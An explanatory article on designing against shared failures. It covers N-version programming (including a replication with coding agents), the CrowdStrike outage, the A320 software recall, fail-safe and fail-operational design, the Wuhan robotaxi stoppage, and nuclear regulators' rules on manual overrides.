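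Keeping the teams apart also creates a difficulty when one team finds an error in the specification. The manager has to tell the others or leave the error in their versions, but the correction may also pass on the first team's view of the problem. Salako and Strigini report that Boeing decided against diverse application software on the 777 because strict isolation would have impeded communication among the developers. They argue that teams need not be completely isolated, since some communication may improve each version by more than it increases the overlap between versions.

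### The experiment repeated with coding agents

Cost was long the main objection to N-version programming, since three versions cost about three times as much as one. Language models have made extra versions cheap. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents, which are language models that use tools to write and run programs.

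Ron and colleagues gave the original specification to five agent systems running 23 models and asked for the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 resulting configurations, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran those 48 programs on a million random inputs.

Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the versions had failed independently. Using different languages and agent systems did not prevent this. Among pairs in which both versions failed at least once, 81 of the 146 pairs in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs, as did 87 of the 158 pairs from different agent systems.

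The program had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. The most common mistake, found in many versions, was to calculate the circle that passes through all three points instead. When the points are almost in a line, that circle can be far larger than the smallest one that contains them.

Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. Their detailed analysis only partly supports this, since it identifies a real ambiguity about angles but describes the circle mistake as a programming shortcut. Knight and Leveson thought that none of the common faults in their experiment came from the specification. According to The Shape of Code, no known published study tests how much a shared specification contributes.

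Majority voting reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three versions and counted how often a majority would have been wrong. The average fell from 387 failures per million for a single version to 131 for a group of three, and 11,844 of the groups never failed.

However, the averages overstate the benefit. One version failed 10,469 times, more than half of the roughly 18,600 failures across all 48 versions. The other 47 averaged about 173 failures each, so most of the apparent improvement comes from outvoting that one version.

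The worst triple failed 419 times. Another 5,451 triples also failed, and most did little better, since the triples that failed averaged about 416 failures each. This is the pattern you would expect if many versions had the same defect. The other two versions in a triple would outvote a single defective one, but a triple with two or three defective versions would fail nearly every time the defect mattered. Voting removed the mistakes found in only one version but did little to prevent failures from the shared defect.

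A buyer would therefore have gained either a lot or almost nothing from a vote among three versions, depending on which three were used. Littlewood had warned of this uncertainty thirty years earlier. More than half of the single versions never failed, so a buyer who could recognise one of these would not have needed a vote. But the acceptance tests were too short to identify them, because a program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has about a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests.

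The study used only one specification and ran each configuration once, with models weaker than current ones. It also tested only for mistakes in the programs, not for outside causes of failure such as a false sensor reading or a lost data link.

### An update that stopped 8.5 million computers

Most fleets run one program, so their operators rely more on controlling its updates. In a staged rollout, an operator releases an update to a small group of machines first and widens the release only if no problem appears. If one does, the operator can roll the machines back to an earlier version. The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 shows the risk of staging one sort of update but not another.

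CrowdStrike sells security software that watches computers for signs of an attack. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an unhandled error can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways the company updated this software. It released new versions of the program in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and let customers stay one or two versions behind. It also sent out small data files describing new attack techniques. These went out quickly and without staging, so that the software could recognise an attack soon after CrowdStrike learned of it.

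The defect entered through the slow route, in a version CrowdStrike released on 28 February 2024 that could check a new type of activity. The new feature's definition listed 21 input fields, but the program supplied only 20. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the tests missed the mismatch partly because they used a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the program never had to look up the missing value. The first four data files for the feature also used a wildcard there, and they worked.

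On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a file that specified a particular value for the twenty-first field. A separate checking program approved the file because it also assumed there would be 21 inputs. When the software on customers' computers tried to read the missing twenty-first value, it read past the end of its data, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it affected 8.5 million Windows devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services. The file did not affect Macs, Linux machines or computers that were off during those 78 minutes.

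Withdrawing the faulty file protected computers that had not yet received it, but Tom's Guide reported that doing so could not help those that had already crashed. The security software loads early when Windows starts, so they could crash again at every restart. GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices* describes the standard remedy, which was to start each computer in safe mode, which loads only the essentials, and delete the file. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* adds that someone had to do this on every machine unless an organisation's administrators could automate it.

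The defect spread through a network, but people had to reach individual computers to do much of the repair. About 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the failure. Microsoft observed that virtual and cloud machines were among the quickest to recover, as were organisations with recent restore points (saved copies of a computer's working state).

CrowdStrike has since added checks on the number of inputs, including one that stops the program from reading past the end of its data. It also now releases each data file in stages, first to a small trial group and then to successively larger "rings" of computers. It waits after each step and can roll the file back if problems appear. Customers can choose when and where to install the files.

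Microsoft also now requires security companies in its antivirus partnership to release updates gradually and monitor the results, according to *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025). It is developing a way for security products to run outside the kernel, where a fault should do less damage. A new feature, quick machine recovery, lets Microsoft send a repair to computers that cannot start normally, so a technician does not have to visit each one.

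### What a trial group can and cannot find

CrowdStrike's new staged rollout would probably have caught the July file. The file crashed computers at the next relevant message from Windows, so even a small trial group would soon have gone offline. But CrowdStrike had already staged the February release that contained the underlying defect, and staging did not reveal it. Customers used that release for almost five months before the July file triggered the defect.

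A trial is therefore best at catching defects that appear quickly in ordinary use. If the operator of the invented 1,000-vehicle fleet installs an update on ten vehicles and watches them for 24 hours, the trial provides 240 vehicle-hours of evidence.

| Defect in the update | Chance that the trial reveals it | Effect of releasing it to all 1,000 vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Stops a vehicle about once every 10 hours | Practically certain | About 100 stoppages an hour |
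| Stops a vehicle about once every 10,000 hours | About 2% | One stoppage every 10 hours, on different vehicles |
| Stops every vehicle on a date three months away | None | No effect for three months, then all 1,000 stop |

A longer trial with more vehicles would help catch the defect that appears once every 10,000 hours. A hundred vehicles running for ten days would have about a 91% chance of revealing it. Even if the defect didn't appear in the trial, vehicles would fail one at a time after the full release, and the operator could roll the update back after the first few failures.

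Adding vehicles to the trial or extending it by a few weeks would not reveal the date defect, because the date would not arrive during the trial. The full release would also look successful, and by the time the date arrived, the operator might have removed the old version from every vehicle. Staged updates can miss a defect in the same way if it appears only when a data link fails or an attacker sends a particular message.

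Engineers can look for such triggers by setting a test machine's clock forward, disconnecting its data link or sending it many random and malformed inputs, a technique called fuzzing. CrowdStrike added fuzzing and fault injection to its plans after the outage. These methods find only triggers that someone thinks to try or that random inputs happen to produce.

The choice of machines for the trial matters too. In CRN's *Microsoft OS Security CVP Weston Is Working With Competitors*, David Weston of Microsoft says that deployment rings should prevent "false assumptions" about location, hardware and other factors. For example, engineers would learn little about how an update handles fog in San Francisco from a trial of ten robotaxis in Phoenix, even after many months.

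### Returning thousands of aircraft to older software

The November 2025 recall of Airbus A320-family aircraft involved a much rarer trigger than CrowdStrike's. On 30 October, a JetBlue A320 cruising near Tampa, Florida, pitched nose-down without a command. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from France's air accident investigators, says the pitch-down lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. It probably happened while control was switching between two of the aircraft's elevator aileron computers, or ELACs, which help move the control surfaces. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* reports 22 injuries.

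On 28 November, Airbus (2025) said that intense solar radiation might corrupt data that the flight controls need. It found the vulnerability in one type of ELAC running software version L104. Airbus told airlines to act immediately, and aviation authorities in Europe and the United States issued emergency orders the same day.

The affected aircraft could not carry passengers again until technicians had replaced or modified the computers. The National (2025) reported that about 6,000 jets were affected, more than half of the global fleet, and that about two thirds could return to the previous software. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates that the work took three hours per aircraft. By 1 December, fewer than 100 aircraft were still waiting, according to *Single event upset* by the Belgian solar-physics centre SIDC.

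This was much easier to repair than CrowdStrike's failure, partly because the aircraft still worked and the earlier software was ready to install. Airlines could land the aircraft as usual and modify them at airports where they had technicians. The order allowed up to three flights without passengers to reach a suitable place. If L104 had made every aircraft lose control at the same moment, the older version would not have helped those in the air.

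A normal staged rollout would probably not have prevented the problem. Thousands of aircraft carried the suspect configuration and the authorities cited one event, so a few dozen aircraft flying for a month would almost certainly have had none. The recall worked because investigators treated that event as evidence about the whole fleet before a second one occurred.

They also acted before they were sure of the cause. A preliminary report by US investigators, reproduced in Adam Report (2026), calls the design of the ELAC software only "a possible contributing factor". Visual Approach's *A320 groundings there was no solar flare* disputes the radiation explanation because it found no unusual solar radiation on 30 October and no reported upsets during a much stronger storm two weeks later. That is a reasonable objection to blaming a solar flare, but it does not rule out a software fault, because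 an event this rare could easily fail to recur during one storm, and a single stray particle can corrupt data on a quiet day.

A rollback can work even if engineers don't fully understand the defect, provided that the earlier version lacks it. But it also removes any improvements in the newer version and can bring back old faults. The A320 rollback remains in place. *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134*, issued by the European regulator EASA in July 2026, still bars L104 from the affected aircraft, although it now also allows computers that came after the older version.

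### The advantages of a uniform fleet

Uniformity also lets one repair reach every copy, as with Waymo's first construction-zone fix. Airlines followed one set of instructions to modify nearly all the affected A320s in a few days. If each airline had used its own flight-control program, each would have had to check for the same fault, then write and test its own correction.

Speed matters most when someone is trying to exploit the defect. CrowdStrike sent its data files to everyone at once because a delay would have left some customers unable to recognise a new attack. After the outage, it stopped sending them until 7 August, according to CIS's *Guidance for CrowdStrike Windows Outage*. Customers presumably had weaker protection against new techniques for nearly three weeks.

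A staged rollout has the same drawback on a smaller scale. Suppose a company has 1,000 computers and a security update for a weakness that attackers already know. It updates ten computers at first, brings the total to 100 after a day and updates the rest after two days. This leaves 990 computers exposed on the first day and 900 on the second, which is 1,890 more computer-days of exposure than if the company had updated them all immediately.

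Suppose also that one update in 1,000 crashes every computer that receives it, and that the trial group always reveals this on the first day. Staging then saves 990 computers once in every 1,000 updates, an average of about one computer per update. If a successful attack is as harmful as a crash, the delay does more harm than it prevents once attackers successfully attack more than about one in 1,900 exposed computers each day. Waiting two days is therefore a low-risk precaution when nobody is exploiting the weakness, but even two hours might be too long when attackers are using it widely.

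This comparison counts 990 separate crashes as no worse than 990 crashes at once. A company that could not operate with all its computers down would have reason to wait longer, unless an attack could also disable them all. It could also keep the stages but shorten them. Installing the July file on a few hundred machines would have exposed its defect within minutes.

An operator can also divide a fleet permanently by installing each of three programs on a third of the vehicles, instead of having all three vote in every vehicle. A defect in only one program would then stop about 333 vehicles instead of all 1,000. But the operator would have three programs to maintain, and probably more defects in total, so partial stoppages might become more frequent. A mistake common to all three programs, like the one about circles, could still stop the whole fleet.

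Keeping some vehicles on an older version of the same program is cheaper than running varied software, but it protects only against defects introduced in later versions. CrowdStrike's customers could keep an older version of its main program, but in the July 2024 outage this helped only those whose version predated the February release. An older version may also lack security fixes, so the vehicles that escape a bad update may be the easiest to attack.

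Existing differences between systems limited both failures. The FAA's order covered 2,007 US-registered aircraft, but only about 550 had a configuration that might need work. The others could keep flying. The CrowdStrike failure left more than 99% of Windows computers unaffected, but that did not help an airline that used CrowdStrike on every check-in desk. To keep checking passengers in, the airline would have needed some desks that did not depend on the same software, or staff who could do the work on paper.

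## What does fail-safe design require when stopping is itself a hazard?

Some shared defects will get past varied software and staged updates, so engineers must also decide what each machine will do when something fails. Usually it should stop, as a lift does when it loses power. Other machines need other ways to detect trouble, and for some of them stopping is more dangerous than continuing.

### Stopping when something is missing

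George Westinghouse's first air brake, in 1869, used compressed air from the locomotive to press the brake shoes against the wheels. If a hose burst or the train came apart, the cars behind the break had no brakes. In his automatic brake, which followed a few years later, a pipe along the train kept a reservoir on each car full of compressed air. When the driver lowered the pressure in the pipe, a valve on each car let air from the reservoir into the brake cylinder. A burst hose also lowered the pressure, so the brakes came on along the whole train.

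But the air slowly leaks, so this design is fail-safe if a hose bursts but not if the compressor is off for hours. In July 2013, firefighters shut down the locomotive of a parked oil train in Quebec to put out a fire. The air holding the train leaked away, the driver had not set enough hand brakes, and the train ran into the town of Lac-Mégantic, where 47 people died. Heavy lorries avoid this weakness with parking brakes that work like the lift's. Air pressure holds back strong springs, which apply the brake if the air escapes.

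A dead man's switch applies the same idea to the operator. A train driver has to keep a pedal or handle in position, and the brakes come on if the driver collapses and lets go. The switch did not stop a train near Waterfall, Australia, in 2003, apparently because the weight of the driver's legs kept the pedal in place after he had a heart attack. The train derailed on a curve, killing him and six passengers. Many trains therefore also have a vigilance device, which sounds an alarm at intervals and applies the brakes if the driver does not press a button.

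A watchdog timer is a similar check on a computer program. It counts down from perhaps a tenth of a second, usually in a circuit separate from the processor, and the program has to reset it before it reaches zero. If the program freezes, the timer runs out, and the circuit restarts the processor or cuts the power to a motor.

The timer detects only a missing reset, so a program that calculates the wrong speed but resets the counter on time will keep running. A restart also helps only if the fault was temporary. After CrowdStrike's faulty update in July 2024, restarting a computer could lead to the same crash.

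Engineers can use the same method to check a data link. A server sends each vehicle a short message, called a heartbeat, every second or so, and the vehicle starts a protective stop if none arrives within a set time. Vehicles will stop in every underpass if the limit is too short, and will drive for a while with nobody able to reach them if it is too long. If all the vehicles depend on one server, its failure makes their timers run out at almost the same moment, and the whole fleet stops together.

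A hardware interlock prevents a dangerous action unless some physical condition holds. The landing doors of a lift, for example, have electrical contacts wired in series, so an open door cuts the supply to the motor and brake. The interlock works even if the controller's program is wrong.

### Therac-25 and the missing interlocks

The Therac-25, a 1980s radiation therapy machine, showed what can happen when software takes over this job. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) installed eleven of the machines in Canada and the United States. Between 1985 and 1987, they gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three died from their injuries. Nancy Leveson, of the N-version experiment, and Clark Turner published the standard investigation in 1993.

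The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. For electrons, it used magnets to spread a weak beam over the treatment area. For X-rays, it needed a beam about a hundred times as strong, which struck a metal target and passed through a filter before reaching the patient. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. The main danger was that the strong beam might come on without the target and filter in place.

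An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software to check the settings.

At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, in 1986, the operator of a radiation therapy machine typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and if the operator finished editing within that time, one part of the program missed the change. The turntable moved to the electron position, but the beam kept its X-ray settings. The screen showed only "Malfunction 54". The operator, who was used to frequent minor faults, pressed a key to proceed, which gave the patient a second dose. Another patient at the clinic received an overdose in the same way less than a month later.

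The Therac-20's software had the same defect. At the University of Chicago, students' unusual typing sometimes blew the machine's fuses, which was a nuisance but harmed no one. Its protective circuits responded to the state of the machine, so they worked even though nobody knew about the defect.

A different defect caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, in 1987. The program checked the equipment's position only when a one-byte counter was not zero, but the counter returned to zero on every 256th pass. If the operator pressed a button at that moment, the beam could come on with the turntable in the wrong place. Correcting the Tyler defect would not have prevented this, but an interlock on the turntable's position could have prevented overdoses from either defect.

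AECL had estimated a four-in-a-billion chance that the computer would select the wrong mode, but its analysis left out programming errors. After an earlier overdose in Ontario, AECL suspected a faulty position switch, modified the hardware and said the machine was at least 100,000 times safer. But every machine still had the software defects. The later corrections included a circuit, independent of the software, that could shut off the beam after a single pulse.

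An interlock protects only against the hazard its designer anticipated. A switch on the turntable would not stop a machine from treating the wrong patient. Interlocks can also jam, and people sometimes bypass them to save time. They are most useful when engineers can describe the dangerous state in simple physical terms, such as a strong beam with no target in place. A switch that detects when a car's model of a construction zone is wrong is much harder to build.

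### A different safe state for each situation

For the Therac-25, the safe state was easy to choose, because an interrupted treatment can continue later. Stopping is usually safe for a stamping press too. If its controller fails, a clutch disconnects the motor and a spring brake holds the ram still, and the factory loses some production. But if the ram is already pressing on someone's hand, stopping is not enough, because the ram has to rise to free the hand.

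Whether a door should unlock or stay locked in a power cut depends on what the owner wants to protect. An electromagnetic lock uses current to hold the door shut, so a power cut unlocks it. This suits an escape route, but a burglar may be able to get in by cutting the supply. In a "fail-secure" lock, springs hold the bolt in place and current withdraws it, so the door stays locked in a power cut. This protects the goods inside but may trap people in a fire. An inside handle that withdraws the bolt mechanically lets people leave while still keeping others out.

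The safe state can also change during a journey. When a passenger pulls the emergency handle on a train, stopping at once makes sense at a platform but not in a long tunnel during a fire. Some trains therefore let the driver postpone the stop until the train has left the tunnel. An aircraft has no safe state until it is on the ground.

The farther a machine is from a safe place to stop, the longer it has to keep working after a fault. These invented cases show how widely the time can vary:

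| Machine | Where it can safely stop | How long it must keep moving |
|---|---|---|
| Lift between floors | Where it is | No time at all |
| Car slowed to 40 km/h, 2 km from an exit | Beyond the exit | 3 minutes |
| Burning train at 80 km/h, 10 km from the end of a tunnel | Outside the tunnel | 7.5 minutes |
| Airliner over an ocean | The nearest suitable runway | Up to several hours |

### Carrying on with less

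A machine that has to keep working needs duplicates of its essential parts and a way to switch between them. On an Airbus A320, each flight-control computer has one unit that calculates commands and another that checks them. If the two disagree, the computer switches itself off and another computer takes over, so the aircraft is fail-operational.

The 2025 recall involved a type of computer called the ELAC. The aircraft has two, one of which normally controls the elevators, which raise or lower the nose. If it fails, the other takes over. If both fail, a different type of computer can move the elevators. It has its own hardware and software, so a defect in the ELACs will not necessarily affect it. If all the computers stop, the pilots can still control the aircraft for a while with a mechanical trim wheel and the rudder pedals.

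The A320 also gives up functions in a planned order. Normally, the computers prevent the pilots from banking too steeply or raising the nose so far that the wings stall. After certain faults, the aircraft loses some of these protections but still smooths the pilots' commands. After further faults, the control surfaces follow the stick directly. Designers call this graceful degradation, and it keeps the aircraft flyable but leaves the pilots more to do.

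A driverless car can also keep running in a degraded mode, but it has no pilot to take on the extra work. It might slow down, stop changing lanes, leave the main road at the next exit and park. Its steering, braking, power and some of its sensing must keep working for a few more minutes after a fault, and duplicating them adds cost and weight.

Engineers often combine a complex controller with a simpler backup. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) describes an established version called Simplex, in which a high-performance controller runs the system until it risks breaking a safety condition, and a verified baseline controller then takes over. The backup can be much easier to verify because it does less, but for the same reason it may be unable to handle the situation in which it takes over.

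Tsai and Hariri tested a related design in a driving simulator. The car had to pass certain checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and reach its goal within a budget. The researchers corrupted its route commands. A monitor predicted the result of each command several steps ahead and rejected any that would make the car unsafe or the trip impossible. A fallback controller then kept the car in its lane and slowed it down.

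The monitor raised the success rate from about 44% to 73% over 108 runs. In all 30 failed runs analysed, the fallback activated but was not sufficient. In 24 of them, the vehicle also failed to maintain basic driving safety, which the researchers define by distance to other vehicles, time to collision and margin to the road edge.

The figure of 30 out of 30 is less striking than it looks, because a run in which the fallback was sufficient would normally have counted as a success. A run could also fail because the car missed a checkpoint, even if it stopped safely at the roadside. In tests without corrupted commands, success ranged from 67% to 100% depending on how far ahead the monitor looked, so the faults may not explain every failure.

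The fallback activated in all the failed runs. Tsai and Hariri found that the mission fault was detected late or not at all in only nine of them, and concluded that the main limitation was the fallback's ability to recover. Slowing down in lane could not undo a wrong turn or create a gap in traffic. The study involved one car with bad commands, not a fleet that had lost its data link, so it is weak evidence of how often a real fallback would fail.

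### When a hundred taxis stop

When one driverless car stops in a traffic lane, other drivers can usually go around it, and a remote assistant can attend to it. If a hundred cars stop across a city, they delay the recovery crews, and the stranded passengers all call the same help line. A stop that is acceptable for one car may therefore be a poor choice for a fleet.

At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, police in the Chinese city of Wuhan began receiving reports of cars blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The cars were from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the internet company Baidu. Police and transport officials went to the scene with Apollo Go staff.

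Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that a traffic police officer said at least 100 cars were affected. A later commentary on the Phoenix news site (凤凰网), *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), puts the number at about 80 to 100, on main roads including Wuhan's second and third ring roads.

*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) includes an account from one passenger, Lu Guanggu. His car stopped abruptly on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. The app still showed the trip as active, and nobody answered his repeated calls to customer service. After about half an hour, an automated message in the car cited a "network issue". His trip, which normally takes 20 minutes, took nearly two hours. Apollo Go offered him a free ride, another free trip and two vouchers worth 20 yuan each.

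Accounts conflict on whether passengers could open the doors. The traffic police officer said they could, but that some were afraid to get out in heavy traffic. Lu said the same about his own car. Spooky (2026) wrote in *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* that some people "simply couldn’t open the car doors". That article, on a website about curiosities, is weaker evidence than statements from an officer and a named passenger, though the doors may have worked in some cars and not others. Even a working door was not much use to someone on an elevated road with traffic passing on both sides.

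The help buttons seem to have worked for only some passengers. Lu's car left the main carriageway after the in-car SOS system responded. Another passenger pressed the emergency button several times but was cut off each time, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). That passenger needed more than 20 calls to reach customer service, and the rescue staff were still slow to arrive. The Phoenix commentary goes further and claims that neither the SOS button nor the phone in the rear screen provided effective help, so passengers had to rely on traffic police.

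Police reported no injuries, but Wang reports that videos showed other vehicles rear-ending some of the stopped cars, and 凤凰网 also describes several such collisions. In faster traffic, the protective stop might have killed someone.

Lu's experience also suggests that at least one car could still drive. If it could leave the carriageway after someone or something responded to the SOS call, the problem was not its motors, steering or brakes. It may have needed an outside instruction or the return of a service it depended on.

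### What is known about the cause

On 1 April, police said only that they suspected a "system failure", and the investigation was still under way. The phrase could mean a defect in the driving software, a failed server, a lost data link or several other things.

Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a breakdown in communication between the cars and the company's central system was a more likely cause than a failure of the driving software. In July, the Phoenix commentary stated as fact that the cars had lost contact with the cloud platform, which triggered their "minimal risk strategy" and made them stop where they were. It did not attribute this to Baidu or the investigators.

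The explanation is plausible because a lost service would account for so many cars stopping at once and fits the automated message about the network. But a software defect might also have cut the connection, and "network issue" could be a standard message for many faults. Baidu does not appear to have published a cause. It had not commented publicly when Wang's article appeared, and it did not reply to a request from Reuters later in April. Reports of the service's return in August still referred only to a cloud system failure, without citing a statement from the company.

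Other operators can't easily check whether their fleets have the same weakness without knowing which connection failed, how long the cars waited before stopping, and why they did not move out of traffic first.

### Permits stop and start again

In April, Chinese authorities told local governments to carry out inspections and tighten supervision of road tests. Later that month, Bloomberg reported that China had suspended new permits for autonomous vehicles. According to Reuters' summary, this meant companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, begin new pilot projects or expand into more cities. Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

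The suspension did not take existing fleets off the road. Only Baidu's service in Wuhan had to stop while the investigation continued. Baidu's competitors Pony.ai and WeRide said their services were running normally. This made sense if the fault was specific to Baidu's system, but other fleets might respond to a lost connection in the same way. Gioino (2026), in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, notes a close parallel in San Francisco, where a blackout in December 2025 led Waymo's cars to block roads.

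By 23 July, China was authorising robotaxis again (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*). On 3 August, Phoenix reported that passengers could again call an Apollo Go car in the economic development zone, Caidian and Hanyang areas of Wuhan. The service had been suspended across the city for about four months, and in early July most of the cars were standing under covers in remote car parks.

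### China's mandatory standard

In February 2026, before the stoppage, China's industry ministry had published stricter draft rules for Level 3 cars. If the driver did not respond to a request to take over, the system would have to be able to move the car somewhere it would not hinder traffic and stop there, according to Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026).

The final standard, GB 44721-2026, covers passenger and goods vehicles at Levels 3 and 4. The authorities issued it on 30 July, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. It is compulsory, whereas the 2024 standard it replaces was only recommended.

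唐 (2026), in *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标*, interviewed Sun Hang, one of the drafters of the new national standard, for the state news agency Xinhua. Sun said that the minimal risk strategy at Level 3 is meant to stop the car at the side of the road without obstructing traffic. At Level 4, the car should reach a safe area where it does not obstruct traffic, which he called a higher requirement. Stopping in the middle of a ring road would achieve neither aim.

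According to the Phoenix commentary, the June draft also required the vehicle's own system to carry out a reasonable control strategy when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, and barred it from leaving the problem to remote staff. TechNode confirms that the final text covers remote assistance, but does not confirm that it kept this wording.

The rule would exclude a design in which a robotaxi needs remote help to get out of the way, because the failure that makes the car stop may also cut off that help. Even as drafted, the rule would not necessarily require the car to finish its trip without a connection. Driving to a lay-by and parking could be a reasonable strategy.

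The standard's tests may not reveal how a whole fleet behaves. The industry ministry's statement, carried by 央视新闻's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026), describes reviews of the manufacturer's safety management and documents, followed by track, road and simulation tests of the driving system. It does not mention a test in which many vehicles lose their connection at the same time. A car that can reliably find an empty lay-by on a test track might still have to stop in the road if twenty others are heading for the same one.

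### Whether to drive on without a connection

A robotaxi that loses contact with its server can't easily detect whether the cause is its own broken antenna or a failed data centre that has cut off other cars too. If the whole fleet might be affected, it is better for each car to accept no new passengers, continue at lower speed to somewhere out of the traffic and park than to stop immediately. An immediate stop may seem cautious to a designer who assumes that only one car is affected.

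Letting a car drive for long without a connection is risky, however, because nobody can help if it meets police directing traffic or a blocked lane. The operator also can't recall the fleet if a dangerous update or an attack caused the disconnection. An attacker could lock out the operator if cars ignore a lost connection, but having them stop at once would let anyone who can disrupt the connection halt the fleet.

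A time limit is a reasonable compromise if the car can use the time to reach a safe place. The limit should depend on the road, since two minutes may be plenty on a quiet street but not on an elevated road with distant exits. Designers also have to make sure that one failed service cannot disable the car's maps, positioning and emergency call all at once.

Some cars will still stop in the road. Shanghai's rules for test and demonstration vehicles, in force since 30 October 2026, require the operator to send staff to an immobilised driverless vehicle within 15 minutes. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide compiled with the help of language models, adds that each remote safety officer may supervise one vehicle by default, or up to three with approval. If a hundred cars stopped at once, the operator would need at least 34 remote officers under that limit, and enough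 staff on the streets to reach every car despite the traffic jams the cars were causing.

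## What makes a manual override usable when the automation has failed?

Staff who reach a stopped robotaxi within 15 minutes still need a way to move it. If they can move it only through the server whose failure stopped it, they will have to wait for the server to recover or a tow truck to arrive. If the car has a steering wheel and a brake release that work without the server, they can drive it to the kerb.

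A manual control has to work without whatever has failed, which may be the automation's software, power supply, sensors or network. The person using it has to know that it is needed, and be able to reach and operate it in time. The automation must not be able to cancel the person's command. Someone has to test the control regularly, because an unused control can be broken for years without anyone noticing.

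### Shutting down a reactor by hand

Nuclear power stations are the most developed example. In many reactors, electromagnets hold control rods above the core. To shut the reactor down, the protection system opens circuit breakers to cut power to the magnets, and the rods drop into the core and stop the chain reaction.

On 25 February 1983, the protection system at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey sent a shutdown signal because the water in a steam generator was too low, but both breakers that should have opened stayed closed. The operators noticed and shut the reactor down by hand about 30 seconds later. The automatic signal relied on a small device in each breaker, and both devices had stuck. The manual switch worked because it also powered a separate coil in each breaker, which could open the breaker without the stuck device.

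The breakers had failed in the same way three days earlier, but nobody had realised because an operator had ordered a manual shutdown at almost the same moment as the automatic system did. A working override can hide a fault in the automation unless someone checks afterwards which of the two took effect.

Salem's shared weakness was mechanical, but a digital protection system can have a shared weakness in its software. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses US reactors, and its guidance for reviewers, *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), warns of identical designs and software and of unidentified connections between redundant parts. It also accepts that engineers can't fully test most digital systems.

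To rule out a common-cause failure by testing alone, an applicant must try every possible combination and sequence of inputs. A system with just 40 on/off inputs has about 1.1 trillion combinations. At a thousand tests a second, trying them all would take 35 years, even without testing different sequences.

### The US policy on digital failures

The commission set its policy on these failures in a 1993 memorandum, SRM-SECY-93-087, and revised it in May 2023 in SRM-SECY-22-0076. *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Veil, 2023) gives the current wording.

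A company that wants to install a digital safety system must assess whether the plant has enough separate layers of defence to cope if the system fails everywhere at once. It must analyse each such failure using realistic assumptions about the plant, a risk calculation, or both. It must then show that it can reasonably prevent the failure or limit its effects, or that the failure would add little to the plant's risk.

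If the company cannot show any of these, it must provide a "diverse means" of protection, which can be a different automatic system or a manual action. The diverse means can do a different job from the failed system if that also protects the plant. The company must document why the same cause is unlikely to disable both.

According to an NRC presentation on the proposed changes, the stricter 1993 policy required a diverse means whenever a common failure could disable a safety function. The NRC guidance now allows an exception if a risk calculation shows that the failure is not significant. A failure meets this test if it raises the yearly chance of core damage by less than one in a million and the yearly chance of a large early release of radioactivity by less than one in ten million, provided that the plant keeps adequate safety margins and layers of defence.

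The policy separately requires the control room to have displays and controls that are independent of the digital system and differ from it in design. Operators must be able to use them to start the plant's most important safety functions by hand, such as stopping the chain reaction and cooling the core, and to see whether those functions are working. A company may propose another arrangement if the plant would be equally safe.

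The guidance also sets out when reviewers should accept such controls:

- The company has shown, through a study of how people perform the task, that the action is both feasible and reliable.
- The equipment works in the conditions the accident would create, and operators can reach it.
- The same cause is unlikely to disable both the manual controls and the digital system.
- The plant's written procedures include the action, and operators have had training in it.

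Where a manual control connects also matters. If a shutdown button sends its signal to the computer that should have shut the reactor down, the button fails when the computer does. The NRC therefore suggests connecting the manual control "downstream" of the equipment that might fail. At Salem, this would not have been enough on its own, because the fault was in the breakers.

The controls can be hardwired, or they can send the operator's command through a second computer if it is unlikely to share the first one's faults. A second computer saves money and space, but it is harder to verify than a wire from a button to a breaker. The N-version experiments showed that programs written by separate teams can contain the same mistake.

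### The position in 2026

The 2023 policy appears to still be in force. The NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025), a rule proposed that December, cites it as the commission's current policy. The rule would add a newer engineering standard to the regulations. Unlike the 1991 version, the newer standard requires designers to address common-cause failures that could defeat a safety system. A timeline by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) gave 30 October 2026 as the publication date for the final rule.

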